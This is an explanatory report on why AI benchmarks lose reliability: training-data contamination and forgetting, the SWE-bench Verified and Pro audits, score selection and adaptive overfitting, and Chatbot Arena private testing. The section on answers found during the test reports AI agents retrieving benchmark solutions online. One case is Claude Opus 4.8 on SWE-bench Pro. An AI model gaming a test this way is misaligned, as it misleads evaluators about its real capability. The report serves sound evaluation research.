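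### Why exposure can fade

The reason is that models forget test questions as they train on other text. In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues inserted the questions only early in training and then continued with fresh text. After five more Chinchilla amounts of text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on questions it had never seen. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeats this design in a later training run and again finds significant forgetting.

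Part of the explanation lies in how training works. With a common method called AdamW, each step first shrinks all the parameters slightly and then adds an adjustment based on the latest examples. The shrinking factor is 1 − γλ, where γ is the learning rate (the size of the steps) and λ is a setting called weight decay. If γ stays constant, the fraction of an adjustment that survives *k* later steps is

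(1 − γλ)^*k* ≈ *e*^(−γλ*k*).

With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, for example, about 5 percent of an adjustment remains after 100,000 steps. On this basis, Bordt and colleagues estimate that OLMo-7B, an earlier model in the Olmo series, had probably forgotten the first 40 percent of its training data by the end of training, and Llama 3 405B the first 10 percent. These estimates are rough, since an early adjustment also influences later ones. In their experiments, models forgot faster than the formula predicts, and forgot some data even without weight decay.

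Fresh training data also matters. When Bordt and colleagues trained the model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens instead of on new text, forgetting stopped before the advantage had disappeared. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise found that more fresh data weakened the effect of contamination.

Bordt and colleagues also tested forgetting in OLMo-7B. They took a partly trained copy and inserted four popular benchmarks into the training data, four times each, which raised its scores by 17 points on average. After 13 percent of the remaining training, 87 percent of that gain had disappeared. The remaining gain was no longer statistically significant on two of the benchmarks and was about 2 points on the other two.

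A test that a crawler collects once, early in a very large training run, may do no harm, because the model can forget it. Making a model forget the items is also a cheaper way to make a test fresh again than building a new model without them. But forgetting gives little protection if the model sees the items late in training. Developers usually finish by training on a much smaller set of worked examples, and little new text follows to displace what the model has learned.

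Spiesberger and colleagues imitated this last stage with 10,000 examples, including 500 variants of MuSR items. They chose that number to match the rate at which they had found variants of MBPP tasks in real training data. After ten passes through the examples, three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 13 to 17 points higher on the items with variants than the same models trained without the variants, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other items. Part of the Olmo model's gap on the other items arose because the uncontaminated version got worse, but a few copies at the end of training can still affect scores more than many at the beginning.

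### New problems matched to an old test

Outsiders cannot retrain a commercial model without the test, but they can give it new questions of the same kind. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues at Scale AI did this for GSM8k, a public set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They hired people to write similar problems without using AI and called the result GSM1k. A second group solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and Zhang and colleagues threw out any problem where the two answers differed. They then selected problems so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8k. Of 2,108 problems, 1,205 remained.

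The comparison is valid only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones. When people saw four old problems and one new one, they picked out the new one 21.8 percent of the time, barely better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Two language models that predate GSM8k also did about equally well on both sets.

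Some newer models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems (Al-Lawati and colleagues cite a figure of 13). Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families showed a gap, but the best models of the time showed little or none. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without one. Its developer seems unlikely to have protected only its largest model from contamination, so Zhang and colleagues lean toward the explanation that strong models had learned to solve such problems, whether or not they had also seen the answers. Even the models with large gaps were not relying only on memorized answers, since Phi-2 lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

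GSM1k is good evidence both that public items can inflate scores and that the inflation can be small. But comparing scores on old and new problems can miss contamination in two ways. A model that solves 95 percent of such problems unaided can gain at most 5 points from memorizing all of them, so a small gap does not mean little exposure. Training on many variants could also raise scores on the old and new problems alike, as it did for both halves of MuSR. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) examines a related problem in AI search agents, which may appear to be finding an answer when they are only checking one memorized in training.

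### SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench, a coding test that leading developers relied on heavily. Each item gives a model a real software project and a description of a problem in it. The model must change the code to fix the problem, and automatic tests that it cannot see check whether the change works. The programmers who fixed the original problem usually wrote these tests. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of the items, with three engineers reviewing each one, and published the 500 that seemed fair as SWE-bench Verified.

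In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that many tasks were flawed after all. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found that 59.4 percent of the tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass.

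In 35.5 percent of the audited tasks, the hidden tests required details that the description did not mention. One task, for example, required a function called `get_annotation`, but that name did not appear in the description. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for extra features that nobody had asked for. The remaining 5.1 percent had other problems. OpenAI had picked tasks that a model often failed, so the 59.4 percent figure does not apply to the whole test. The flawed tasks number 82, or 16.4 percent of the 500. A model that solved all the other tasks but none of these 82 would score 83.6 percent, not far above the best score at the time.

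The second reason is contamination, which OpenAI began to suspect when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers had judged almost impossible. One task required a setting called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that this setting had been added to the software around version 4.1, and a prediction that the hidden tests would check for new behavior.

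OpenAI then used its GPT-5 model to probe GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for memorized details of each task. GPT-5 was given the task, the original fix and 15 turns to try different approaches. Another model rated how much specific information came out, and a separate check guarded against cases where GPT-5's own prompts had given away the answer. All three tested models could reproduce the original fix or exact task details for at least some tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a task's description and its fix from little more than an identification number.

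This shows beyond reasonable doubt that the models had seen some of the material. It does not show how much this exposure raised their scores, because OpenAI did not report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite or how each would have scored without it. The 31 surprising successes account for 6.2 points, slightly more than the total improvement over the previous six months, but some of them may have been good guesses.

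OpenAI's two complaints are worse together than separately. Memorizing the fix for a fair task helps only a model that would otherwise have failed. But even an excellent programmer who follows the description will usually fail a flawed task, and the surest way to pass is to have seen the original fix. Suppose two models both solve the 418 tasks in which OpenAI found no flaw, but one has memorized the hidden requirements of 20 flawed tasks and the other those of 50. They score 87.6 and 93.6 percent, and the six-point difference comes entirely from memorization. The problem grows as models improve, because once the best ones solve nearly all the fair tasks, their scores differ mainly on the flawed ones.

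### The recommended successor

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder test of the same type with 731 public tasks. OpenAI's probing had found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, less than five months after making it. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. An automated review with a final human check flagged 27.4 percent, and a separate review by engineers flagged 34.1 percent. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives the example of a task whose description called for one space where the hidden test expected two. The blog post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent audit of the whole test, which found that 15 to 24 percent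 of the tasks could not be solved as written.

The best score on the public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months, which is surprisingly high for a test with so many faults. In the automated review, 4.1 percent of all tasks had tests that were too lenient. Most of the other broken tasks, about 23 percent of the total, wrongly rejected good solutions or misled the model. A model that failed all of those and passed everything else would score about 77 percent. The best models must therefore have passed some tasks that they could not have solved just by reading the description correctly. They could have guessed well, remembered the fix or looked it up, and OpenAI's figures cannot show which.

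As of late 2026, developers still cite SWE-bench Pro, but its most prominent backer, OpenAI, no longer recommends it. OpenAI did not name a replacement but called for new tests that experienced programmers write specifically for AI models.

### Answers found during the test

A model with internet access can look up answers while it is being tested. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes this from contamination of training data because it can happen even when the test is newer than the model. Even a model trained only on text from before 1931 could copy an answer if it had a web browser.

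Han and colleagues measured the effect with three search agents from the company Perplexity. For about 3 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, the agents found a copy of the test with answers on Hugging Face, a website for sharing datasets. When the researchers blocked that site, accuracy on the affected questions fell by about 15 percent. That amounts to roughly half a point on the whole test, though other websites may also have held answers.

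Wang and colleagues found more exposure on older medical tests. Their agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the MedMCQA questions, and they estimated the largest score inflation on any of the tests at 4 percent. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another test, MedQA. But it got 99 percent right with web access and 97 percent without, so the leaks made little difference to its score.

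Programming tests can be more vulnerable because the original fix is often easy to find online. The coding-tool company Cursor examined how Claude Opus 4.8 had solved tasks in SWE-bench Pro and judged that in 63 percent of its successes, the model had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. When Cursor restricted internet access and removed the project's later history, Claude's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. If the restrictions affected only the tasks with retrieved fixes, Claude could still solve about three-quarters of those tasks without retrieving the fix.

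Other evaluators have found much less of this. CAISI, NIST's center for testing AI, reports that at least 0.1 percent of its runs on SWE-bench Verified and at least 0.3 percent on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, succeeded because the model had found the solution. Anthropic found 11 cases of unintended solutions when Claude Opus 4.6 took BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, the model still got 8 of them right, and its score fell only from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. The differences between evaluators probably depend more on the test setup than on the models, since an agent can copy only what the setup lets it reach.

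This kind of contamination is also the easiest to reverse. *SWE-bench Verified*, a page where the research organization Epoch AI publishes its own results, describes running the test offline and deleting all project history from after the problem arose. The same model can then retake the test without copying the fix, although it may still have memorized it during training. A test of web search needs the connection, and blocking individual sites is only a partial remedy. Valyu, a search agent that appears to rely on selected sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no leaked answers to the MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78 percent on a test built from PubMed articles.

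### What detection can and cannot show

The most direct way to detect contamination is to search the training data for the test items, but outsiders can rarely do this because most developers keep their data private. Developers typically search for long runs of matching words or characters, which finds copies but almost no rewordings. Spiesberger and colleagues applied several published filters to the variants of test items they had found, and no single filter caught more than 6.5 percent of them. For the MBPP tasks, all the filters together caught 0.57 percent. A developer can therefore truthfully report that it removed every match even if it trained on close variants of the whole test.

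Spiesberger and colleagues used another AI model to judge whether two differently worded items set the same task. This catches far more matches, but it also makes mistakes. For instance, it missed 30 percent of the cases in which people judged that a training example covered only part of a CodeForces problem, or that the problem covered only part of the example.

Researchers who can't see the training data can check how much probability a model assigns to the exact wording of a test, which should be higher if the model trained on it. Zhang and colleagues found that models which gave a higher probability to GSM8k's text also tended to have a larger gap between their scores on the old and new problems. The relationship explained only about a third of the variation (*r*² = 0.36), so it supports the idea that some models had memorized items but is weak evidence about any particular model. A model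 can also assign a high probability to ordinary wording it has never seen.

Reciting an item is stronger evidence that a model has seen it, at least if the item contains details that nobody could guess. But failure to recite an item is weak evidence that the model has not seen it. In the FictionalQA experiment, models learned facts from documents under different conditions from those in which they memorized text word for word. A different prompt might also have made the model recite the item, which is why OpenAI allowed 15 turns.

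Even a perfect recitation of test items does not show how much contamination has raised a model's score. If a model has memorized the answers to a share *m* of the items and would have solved a proportion *p* of those items anyway, its score rises by *m*(1 − *p*). A model that can recite half of a test but would have solved 90 percent of that half unaided scores 5 points too high. Another model can recite only a tenth of the test, but those items are flawed or very hard, and it would have solved only 10 percent of them unaided. It scores 9 points too high, although a probe would find five times as much contamination in the first model.

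Finding *p* requires a comparison, such as rerunning a test with the leaks blocked, training a model with and without the test items, or giving a model new problems of matched difficulty. All of these take more resources than a recitation test, and outsiders are seldom able to train a model both ways. Developers and critics therefore often have good evidence that a model has seen a test without knowing whether its score is off by ten points or not at all.

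## Overfitting through repeated scoring, even when questions stay hidden

A developer who never sees a test's questions can still fit a model to them, because every score gives some information about the answers. In the extreme case, a developer could work out the answers to a true-or-false test by changing one at a time and checking whether the score rises. Keeping whichever version of a model scores best can also cause adaptive overfitting. In theory, a few hundred submissions can make a score badly misleading, but researchers have found little adaptive overfitting in the benchmarks they have studied most closely.

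### Models chosen in advance

The harmless case is a useful starting point. Suppose developers fix *k* models before anyone scores them, and then run each one on the same *n* hidden items. Each score will differ from the model's true success rate by chance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, puts the chance that a given score is off by more than ε at no more than 2 exp(−2ε²*n*). The chance that at least one of the *k* scores is off by that much cannot be greater than the sum of the separate chances (the "union bound"), so it is at most

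2*k* exp(−2ε²*n*).

If we set this to 5 percent and solve for ε, we get a margin of √(ln(40*k*)/(2*n*)) that holds for all the models at once with 95 percent confidence. For a test of 1,000 items, the margin is 4.3 points for one model, 7.0 points for 400 models and 9.4 points for a million. The figure for one model is wider than the three points in the opinion-poll calculation because Hoeffding's inequality gives a conservative bound that holds for any success rate. Because the margin depends on *k* only through its logarithm, a test used only in this way would hardly wear out.

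The "dataset decay" that Thompson and colleagues describe in open scientific data can also happen without anyone adapting to earlier results. It is slower than the shrinking significance thresholds suggest. If each test uses up half of the remaining allowance for false positives, the tenth researcher's threshold is about 500 times stricter than the first's, but for a typical statistical test the tenth researcher needs an effect only about 1.8 times as large.

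### When each submission depends on earlier scores

The guarantee fails once developers use the scores to decide what to submit next. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple way to exploit this. A slightly stronger version works as follows.

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer who knows nothing about the subject submits 400 lists of random answers. Each list scores close to 50 percent, but seldom exactly 50. A list that scores 49 percent would score 51 with every answer reversed, so the developer reverses each list that scored below half. Nearly all the lists are now slightly better than chance on this test. For each question, the developer then takes the answer that most of the lists give. The combined list scores about 69 percent, although the developer would still get only about 50 percent on new questions.

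The arithmetic takes three steps:

1. The number of correct answers on a random list varies around *n*/2 with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. After the reversals, the average list is √(*n*/2π) items above half, or 12.6 items out of 1,000. Each of its answers is therefore right with probability 1/2 + 1/√(2π*n*), which is 51.3 percent.
2. On any one item, the correct answer can expect *k*/√(2π*n*) votes more than half of the *k* votes. With 400 lists, that is a lead of 5 votes. The number of correct votes varies by chance with a standard deviation of √*k*/2, or 10 votes.
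3. The lead is thus about half a standard deviation, or √(2*k*/(π*n*)) in general. A normally distributed quantity whose average is half a standard deviation above the cutoff falls on the right side of it about 69 percent of the time.

When *k* is small compared with *n*, the final score is approximately

1/2 + (1/π)√(*k*/*n*).

The undeserved gain therefore grows as the square root of *k*/*n*. The score is 60 percent with 100 lists, 69 percent with 400 and 79 percent with 1,000. If the developer had fixed 401 lists in advance, probably none of the scores would be off by more than 7 points, but here the last one is off by 19.

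Blum and Hardt's version throws away the lists that score below half instead of reversing them. Throwing them away would lower the score to about 64 percent. They tried this version in a simulated contest with 12,000 answers, of which 4,000 counted toward the leaderboard. The final list did much better than chance on those 4,000 but no better on the other 8,000.

The union bound fails here because it has to cover every model the developer might have submitted, including those that different scores would have prompted. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the "garden of forking paths". A score on *n* items can take *n* + 1 values, and the developer may respond differently to each. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that this allows up to (*n* + 1)^(*k*−1) possible submissions by round *k*. Replacing *k* with that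 number in the union bound gives a margin that grows roughly as √(*k* ln *n*/*n*). Apart from the logarithm, this is the same growth as in the majority-vote example, so that example is close to the worst case. For 400 submissions and 1,000 items, the margin is more than 100 points, so the bound guarantees nothing.

### Reporting only clear improvements

A test's keeper can slow this down by releasing less information. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, limits how often teams can submit and rounds the scores, but Blum and Hardt show that rounding to the fifth decimal place, as Kaggle did, does not stop the majority-vote trick. They propose an algorithm called the Ladder, which works with error rates (the share of items a model gets wrong):

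1. Compute the new submission's error rate on the hidden items.
2. If it is lower than the best rate reported so far by more than a fixed step η, report it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
3. Otherwise, report the previous best rate again.

A developer whose submission fails to improve clearly on the best learns nothing else about it. Since an error rate cannot fall below zero, there can be only about 1/η improvements, however many submissions the developer makes. This leaves far fewer possible histories for the union bound to cover. After *k* submissions, the probability that the reported rate differs from the true error rate of the best model so far by more than ε + η is at most

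exp(−2ε²*n* + (1/η + 2) ln(4*k*/η) + 1).

A smaller step makes the reported scores more precise but allows more improvements, each of which reveals information about the test set. The best step size is roughly (ln(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), which gives an error of the same order. So the error again grows only with the logarithm of *k*, even if the developer adapts every submission to earlier scores. In *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017), Hardt shows that a randomized version reduces the error from the order of 1/*n*^(1/3) to 1/*n*^0.4.

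These results describe how errors shrink on large tests, and the guarantee can be weak on a small one. For 1,000 items and 400 submissions, the inequality gives a margin of about 34 points at best, which is too wide to be useful. The Ladder did much better in practice. In Blum and Hardt's simulated attack, its error stayed within the range expected for random lists chosen in advance. They also reran a real Kaggle contest with 1,785 submissions from 200 teams, using a version that sets the step size automatically. The ranking hardly changed, and the differences were not statistically significant. The main drawback is that a developer may not find out about a small but real improvement.

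### A budget that runs out

Thresholdout, another defense, explicitly limits how much a test set can be used. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues designed it for an analyst who can use a training set freely and wants to check results against a hidden set that is available only through the algorithm (*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, 2015). When the analyst submits a model, the algorithm compares its accuracy on the two sets. If the two accuracies differ by less than a threshold (with some random noise added), it returns the accuracy on the training set, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, the model has probably overfit the training data, so the algorithm returns the accuracy on the hidden set, again with noise, and subtracts one from a budget *B*. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

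In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues tested repeated use of a hidden set on artificial data in which none of the 10,000 attributes had any connection with the labels. The analyst chose attributes that seemed to predict the labels in both the training set and the hidden set, and combined 500 of them into a model. With an ordinary hidden set of 10,000 examples, the model seemed to be more than 63 percent accurate, though no model could truly do better than 50 percent. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting to the hidden set, and its answers were off by at most about 4 points, the size of the threshold.

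The budget is as close as anything to a digital resource that literally runs out. Suppose several developers share a Thresholdout server with a budget of 100. Each time one of them submits a model that has overfit its training data, the budget falls by one, and when it reaches zero, the server stops answering everyone. The hidden file is unchanged, but each of these submissions leaves less for the other developers, whether one counts benefits or quantities. Queries on which the training and hidden sets agree don't reduce the budget, however many people make them.

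The scarcity is real even though the server's designer chooses *B*, because a larger budget requires more hidden items to keep the answers equally reliable. In Dwork and colleagues' bound, the number of items grows roughly as the square root of *B*, so four times the budget requires about twice as many items. *The Everlasting Database*, by Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, proposes a system that charges for each query and spends the money on collecting new data, so that it can keep answering indefinitely.

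A better objection is that the budget protects against the worst possible user. When it reaches zero, the server can no longer guarantee its answers, but they may still be accurate, and with ordinary users they might remain so for years. An empty budget therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the test is worn out. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) includes a similar qualification when it says that once information from a test set has leaked to the person building models, "it can never be a true test set again in the strictest sense". Experiments are needed to find out how much such leakage matters in practice.

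### Thousands of submissions on Kaggle

Most benchmarks and competitions report the score without using Ladder or Thresholdout. If worst-case overfitting were typical, they should have stopped working long ago.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked for signs of this kind of overfitting in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part and a private part. Teams see their scores on the public part during the competition, so they can overfit it. They see their scores on the private part, which determine the winner, only at the end. The split is normally random, so the two parts should be equally hard, and a model that scores much higher on the public part has probably overfit it.

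Roelofs and colleagues found very little overfitting of this kind. Among the 34 competitions scored by plain accuracy, the average gap between public and private scores was mostly within 2 points, and about as often negative as positive. Five competitions had larger gaps. One had not split its data randomly. The others had very small test sets, one with only 90 public items, except for one that had about 4,000 items from the brain recordings of just seven people.

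In one speech recognition contest, repeated scoring did far less damage than it could have in the worst case. Teams made 24,263 submissions to a test with only 3,171 public items. On a yes-or-no test of that size, someone with no skill could score about 99 percent on the public items by submitting that many random lists of answers and using their scores to combine them by majority vote. In the actual contest, the best tenth of submissions did slightly better on the private part of the test than on the public part.

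Some competitions showed signs of mild overfitting. In a contest to predict insurance purchases, the top tenth of submissions scored about a point higher on the public part of the test set than on the private part. In several competitions, more submissions had unusually large gaps between the two scores than chance would explain. This was most common among the top submissions, where one would expect overfitting, but the statistical test assumed that submissions were independent, and many probably were not. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting.

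Kaggle's rules also discourage overfitting. The private part decides who wins, so overfitting the public part doesn't help a team win. A developer that advertises its score on a public benchmark faces no such check. But prizes do not always prevent the problem. Varoquaux reports in *Model evaluation, a machine-learning bottleneck* that analysts overfit the public data in a contest with 10,000 euros in incentives for predicting autism from brain images. The effect therefore occurs outside simulations, even though the review of OpenML reported no documented case.

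### Rebuilding CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Two image recognition benchmarks provide evidence from outside competitions. CIFAR-10 has small pictures in ten categories, and ImageNet has larger ones in a thousand. Researchers had tuned models on both for almost a decade, often using the same images on which they reported their results. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, drawing images from the same sources and having people label them according to the original instructions. The new test sets had 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

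Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the loss was equivalent to about five years of progress. It would be natural to conclude that years of reuse had inflated the original scores. But the drop from an old test set to a new one has three possible sources:

- adaptive overfitting to the old items
- a difference in difficulty between the two sets
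- random variation in which images ended up in the new set

With 10,000 images, random variation accounts for about a point. To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared models from different years. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning on the same images, so if overfitting caused the drops, later models should have fallen furthest. In fact, they tended to fall least. The new scores followed these lines closely:

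- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7
- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Both slopes are greater than 1, so each additional point on the old test corresponded to more than one additional point on the new one. The best CIFAR-10 model dropped from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, while a much older one dropped from 88.5 to 77.5. On ImageNet, even a method from before the era of neural networks lost 11 points, about as much as the newest models. The order of the models hardly changed on either benchmark.

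Recht and colleagues therefore think that the new images were slightly harder, despite their care. When they used only the easiest images they had collected, the models scored almost exactly as they had on the original ImageNet test. This rules out the possibility that a decade of competition had produced gains only on the old images, though a change in difficulty could still hide a point or two of overfitting. Even an 11-point drop on a new test isn't necessarily a sign that the old one has eroded.

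### Why the worst case did not occur

One reason is that models resemble each other. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were, on average, both right or both wrong on 85 percent of images. If their errors had been independent, models this accurate would have agreed on only 62 percent. When a new model mostly gets the same images right as the last one, the developer learns little from its score, and choosing the higher score is less likely to reward luck. Even ignoring similarity, developers who fixed their models in advance could test about 257,000 typical ImageNet models on its 50,000 images before the risk of any score being off by more than a percentage point reached 5 percent. Accounting for similarity allows about four times as many. For CIFAR-10 models produced by an automated search, which were even more alike, it allows about ten times as many.

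Repeated scoring also causes less overfitting when each question has more possible answers. The majority-vote trick works well on yes-or-no items because a random guess is right half the time and a wrong answer reveals the right one. With a thousand categories, a random guess is almost always wrong, and learning that it was wrong leaves 999 possibilities. In *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), Feldman, Frostig and Hardt prove that with *m* equally plausible answers, an attacker needs at least *m* times as many submissions to gain the same advantage, up to logarithmic factors. They also attacked ImageNet, starting from a good model and considering only its two most likely answers for each image, which turned the task back into something like a yes-or-no test. Their best attempt gained about 3 points from 5,000 submissions. The same number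 of random lists would have gained about 10 points on a yes-or-no test of the same size.

By the same reasoning, a mathematics test that asks for a number should be harder to overfit than one with four options per question. But the difficulty depends on how many answers are still plausible after a good model has narrowed them down, and that number is often small.

Nobody was attacking these benchmarks, and Feldman and colleagues think a well-intentioned researcher is unlikely to stumble on a strategy as sophisticated as theirs. Blum and Hardt write that researchers who use the test only to check whether a new model clearly beats their previous best are in effect applying the Ladder themselves. But any such protection depends on developers' habits, which can change without anyone else noticing.

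### Rankings outlast scores

In an essay published by the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt, who worked on many of these studies, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Under statistical theory, test sets should be kept locked away. Researchers put them on the internet instead, yet the field made rapid progress. Hardt argues that people mostly needed rankings, which hold up much better than scores. Models that do well on CIFAR-10 tend to do well on ImageNet, and those that do well on ImageNet tend to do well elsewhere. Researchers also built ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible except in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, the ranking was the same, although accuracies generally do not carry over from one dataset to another.

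The similarity between models helps explain this. The gap between two models' scores depends only on the items that only one of them gets right. If two equally good models differ on 15 percent of the items instead of 38 percent, the typical chance error in the gap is more than a third smaller. Harder items also tend to lower every model's score together, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

Years of heavy use therefore did very little to make CIFAR-10 or ImageNet less useful for telling which of two methods works better. Both were poor guides to how often a model would label a new photograph correctly, but mostly because accuracy had always depended on small details of how people select the images.

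### Do these results carry over to language models?

Hardt gives reasons for doubt in the same essay. Researchers trained ImageNet-era models on a common training set, so all the models had the same preparation for the test. Language models learn from huge collections of web text, and a weaker model may rank higher because its training data happened to include more material like the test. Many rankings also combine results from several tasks, and adding weak models to such a benchmark can change the order of the strongest ones.

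These are reasons why language model rankings may be less stable, but they are not evidence that repeated scoring is the cause. The best evidence on that is indirect. Zhang and colleagues wrote new school mathematics problems to match an old public test, and the strongest models did about as well on the new ones. Memorized answers or adaptive overfitting would have produced a gap, so neither can have inflated those models' scores by much. However, this was only one test, and the strongest models were already doing very well on it.

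Test size is a more definite difference. ImageNet's figures come from 50,000 images, while the coding test SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks. On a test that small, publishing only the best of several scores can noticeably inflate the result. Suppose a developer has twenty versions of a model, each able to solve 80 percent of all tasks of the relevant kind. It scores them all on 500 tasks and publishes the best result. If the versions made independent errors, the published score would be about 3.3 points too high on average. If any two versions had the same outcome on 85 percent of the tasks, it would be about 2.3 points too high. With 10,000 tasks, the error would be less than a point in both cases. The best published score on SWE-bench Verified rose by only 6 points in its last six months as a leading benchmark, so an error of 2 or 3 points would have been a large part of the apparent progress.

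Choosing the luckiest of twenty versions inflates the developer's score, but it does not use up the test the way catching fish uses up a stock. Another developer who starts afresh can learn as much from the 500 tasks as before. The effect builds up only if the choice influences later models, for instance because the developer improves the lucky version further or competitors copy its methods. The immediate harm to other developers is that they rank lower than they should.

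### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about this kind of selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began in 2023 and has no fixed set of questions. A visitor types in any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The operators turn the votes into a score for each model with the Bradley–Terry method, which accounts for each opponent's strength. Developers cannot simply memorize the test because new questions arrive every day, but they can still benefit from choosing among scores.

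*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analyzed about two million of these comparisons. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models. The paper found that some companies had tested many unreleased versions at once and did not have to publish all the results. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before releasing Llama 4, and Google had 10 between January and March 2025. Picking the best of several scores breaks an assumption of the Bradley–Terry method, because the published score is the highest of several noisy estimates instead of a single unbiased one.

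How much this adds to a score is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their text gives two different results. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena, which operates the leaderboard, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on how much the versions differ, and that the researchers chose this amount arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

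Singh and colleagues also ran a real experiment, entering the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replied that the difference is ordinary noise, since the margins of error, around 20 points each way, overlap. But this noise is why entering a model several times can raise its best score. With margins of that size, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. That is much less than 100 points, but still enough to pass several competitors. More votes per version would shrink this inflation.

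Real versions are not identical, and some of the benefit comes from finding a better model. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help companies find their best models. This is a fair answer for the part of the gap that reflects real preferences among the site's visitors, but not for the part that is luck, and a company choosing by score alone cannot tell the two apart. The operators also stressed in an early reply that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. As the programmer Simon Willison complained, this misses the point about cherry-picking, since a company can use the scores to choose which model to release.

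Private testing also gives companies data, because a company whose model is on the site can collect the questions that visitors ask it. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of versions they were testing from one to three, the share of questions they collected rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent. In a separate experiment, they raised the share of Arena data in the training mix from zero to 70 percent. This increased the win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 items with an AI judge, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much on the Arena itself.

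The operators' strongest argument is that the bias fades as new visitors vote on the version a company has chosen, because their votes did not influence the choice. If a model's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes, another 3,000 should cut the error by about half. If a company tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena plans to label the score provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in after release. On a hidden test with fixed questions, the bias does not fade. Running the chosen model on the same 500 tasks again mostly repeats the lucky result, so the score stays too high until someone writes new tasks.

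## Telling erosion apart from saturation, ageing and practice for the task

People can stop trusting a test for reasons other than its use. Models may have become too good for it, its answers may be out of date, or some of its items may have been faulty from the start. These problems matter as much as contamination to someone who needs a reliable score. But they would also affect a test that nobody had published or reused, so they are not evidence that using a test set uses it up.

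Suppose a test's authors write twice as many items as they need, publish a random half and keep the other half secret. Years later, they score the current models once on the secret items. Only a problem confined to the published half counts as erosion, because a problem that affects both halves equally would have arisen without publication or use.

### What goes wrong even in a drawer

A test is saturated when the best models score so high and so close together that their scores no longer show which is better. MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1998, is a standard example. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, report that current methods read about 99.87 percent of its digits correctly and that it is now considered essentially solved. Keeping half of the digits secret since 1998 would not have prevented this, because a model that can read almost any handwritten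 digit can read the secret ones too.

Answers also go out of date. For decades the correct answer to "Which country has the most people?" was China, but India overtook it in 2023. An answer key written before then is now wrong even if nobody has used the test. Under the old key, a model trained on recent text loses a point for correctly answering "India", while an older model still gets the point for "China".

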